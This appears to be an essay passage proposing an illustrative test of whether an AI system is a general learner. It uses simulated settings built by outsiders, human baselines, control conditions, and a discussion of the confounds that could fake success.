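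DeepMind's XLand generates a huge variety of games in simulated three-dimensional worlds. In 2021, the company tested agents on games it had kept out of training, including versions of hide-and-seek. AdA, a later agent, also learned unfamiliar XLand tasks within a few attempts, but Pappalardo notes that it received information about the goal and the rules. XLand is therefore good evidence that agents can learn many tasks of one family, but the agents had little of each task to formulate themselves.

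A learner can be general in several respects, and a test should vary each one separately. A cleaning robot may be able to clean every floor in one building but fail in other buildings, or it may clean any building but be unable to do other jobs. It may also need a complete description of each job. Testers can check this by removing details from the instructions one at a time until the robot fails.

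### An illustrative test

The following test combines these parts. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, but nothing in it requires new technology.

1. On 1 March, the developers hand over the system, including its weights, harness, tools and stored notes. An independent body runs it from then on and can detect any change to the files.
2. After that date, 20 outsiders from different occupations each build two simulated settings, 40 in all. One is a ferry company, another a seed bank, and a third a village with its own board game. Each has records, equipment and a few inhabitants who answer questions.
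3. The system gets 1,500 actions in each setting with no stated purpose, no reward and no verifier. It may practise whatever it likes, write notes or change its own weights.
4. In 30 settings, the outsider then reveals a purpose in one sentence, such as "The islanders should be able to rely on the ferry." The system has 500 more actions to serve it. In the other 10 settings, nobody reveals a purpose, and the system has to choose a project itself.
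5. Ten adults with no experience of the field go through each setting under the same rules.
6. Three judges mark every result without knowing who or what produced it. For the ferry, they run the simulated company for another year and see how the islanders fare.
7. Thirty days later, the system and the adults return to each setting, where some things have changed, and receive a related purpose without another period of free practice. In between, the system has worked in the other settings.
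8. A public log records every human decision that affects a run after 1 March.

To serve the ferry's purpose, the system has to decide whether "rely" means punctual sailings, few cancellations or enough seats. It might ask the islanders, or look up what they complained about last winter. It also has to work out how to check whether a new timetable helps. The judges have a standard, but they don't reveal it or score the system until the work is over.

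The human comparison is the expensive part, since paying 400 adults $25 an hour for 30 hours each would cost $300,000. Without their results, nobody could tell whether a low score meant a weak learner or an impossible setting. The test limits actions rather than hours because a computer can act much faster than a person, and the test should compare how much each learns from the same amount of experience. A separate limit on computing, say $500 per setting, would prevent a system from replacing learning with an enormous search.

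The log should record different kinds of help separately. An inhabitant may answer a question, because the adults can ask the same one. An engineer may restart the system after a crash, as long as the restart is logged. If anyone rewrites the prompt, cleans the records or picks a target, that run ends, because the person and the system have become what Weng calls joint performers.

### Controls and what the results would mean

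In the 30 settings with a purpose, fresh copies of the system also go through two controls. In one, a computer sets each practice task by picking something measurable at random, such as the number of passengers on a pier, and the system practises predicting or changing it. In the other, an experienced teacher, who also doesn't know the purpose, draws up a curriculum. Both controls use the same 1,500 actions. A further copy gets no practice, to show what the system could already do.

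Here are five possible outcomes, with the median adult's mark set to 100. The last column of marks shows how the copy that chose its own practice scored after 30 days.

| Own choice | Random | Teacher | No practice | After 30 days | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 61 | 88 | 40 | 86 | The system chooses practice well, learns from it and remembers |
| 63 | 61 | 88 | 40 | 58 | It learns well when taught but chooses practice no better than chance |
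| 92 | 61 | 88 | 40 | 43 | It chooses and learns well but forgets |
| 93 | 92 | 94 | 91 | 92 | It could do the tasks already |
| 44 | 42 | 45 | 40 | 41 | It hardly learns, whoever chooses the practice |

If the gap between the system's own choices and random ones typically varies by 20 points from setting to setting, the standard error of the average gap over 30 settings is 20/√30, or about 3.7 points. Chance could then easily produce an average gap of 2 points, but not one of 31.

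The 10 settings without a purpose need a separate score, based on how novel, difficult and useful the system's chosen projects are. A system might do as well as the adults when a sentence gives it a purpose, but choose trivial projects when it has none. It would still meet the threshold for a general learner, which allows someone else to supply the purpose. Doing well in these settings too would be evidence of task selection in a stronger sense, though the system's idea of a worthwhile project might still come from its training.

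### What could fake success

Prior knowledge is the most likely cause of a misleading result. A model that has read thousands of pages about timetables may write a good one without learning anything about this ferry company. New settings don't prevent this, because the outsiders will borrow from the world they know. The copy without practice would reveal the problem, as in the fourth row of the table. Outsiders can also include facts that contradict ordinary expectations, such as islanders who travel mainly at night. The aim is to separate what the system learned during the test from its prior knowledge, not to remove that knowledge, which the adults have as well.

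The harness can also contain human help. Instructions such as "first interview the staff, then list their complaints, then choose a measurable target" would formulate much of the task before the system started. Freezing the harness on 1 March stops developers from adapting it to the settings, but it doesn't remove such general advice. The independent body should publish the harness and repeat some runs with a plain one that keeps the system's memory but gives no advice. It should also cut the connection to the outside world, in case a tool passes difficult questions to a person.

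A narrow set of tasks is harder to detect, because 40 settings can look more varied than they are. If 36 of them are office jobs with good written records, a system that scores 100 in those and 0 in the other four will average 90. The report should give the score for each setting as well as the average. The outsiders who build the settings should come from many occupations and should not see each other's work, or they may all build similar office settings.

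Repeating the test creates another version of this problem, because developers who know the format can train their next system on similar settings, as they can with ARC-AGI-3. Each edition would need new settings, and some would need a new format. Even then, a good result would be evidence only for the range of tasks that the outsiders had thought of.

### Where AutoML stops

Auto-WEKA would stop at step 3 because, with 1,500 actions and no target, it would have nothing to minimise and couldn't begin to practise. It also couldn't use the sentence about the islanders in step 4, because it needs a table with a column to predict.

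Suppose a data scientist steps in, decides to predict late sailings, and supplies the data and an error measure. Auto-WEKA might then produce an excellent model, perhaps better than any of the adults could build. But her choices, recorded in the log, would already have ended the run.

Combining Auto-WEKA with Trane would get somewhat further. Trane could generate hundreds of questions from the ferry company's records, and Auto-WEKA could train a model for each. The result would resemble the random control, because neither program can tell which questions matter. Once given the purpose, neither program could connect "rely on the ferry" to any of the models. An agent that made that connection itself could still call Auto-WEKA to train the model it needed, and the log would record no human decision.
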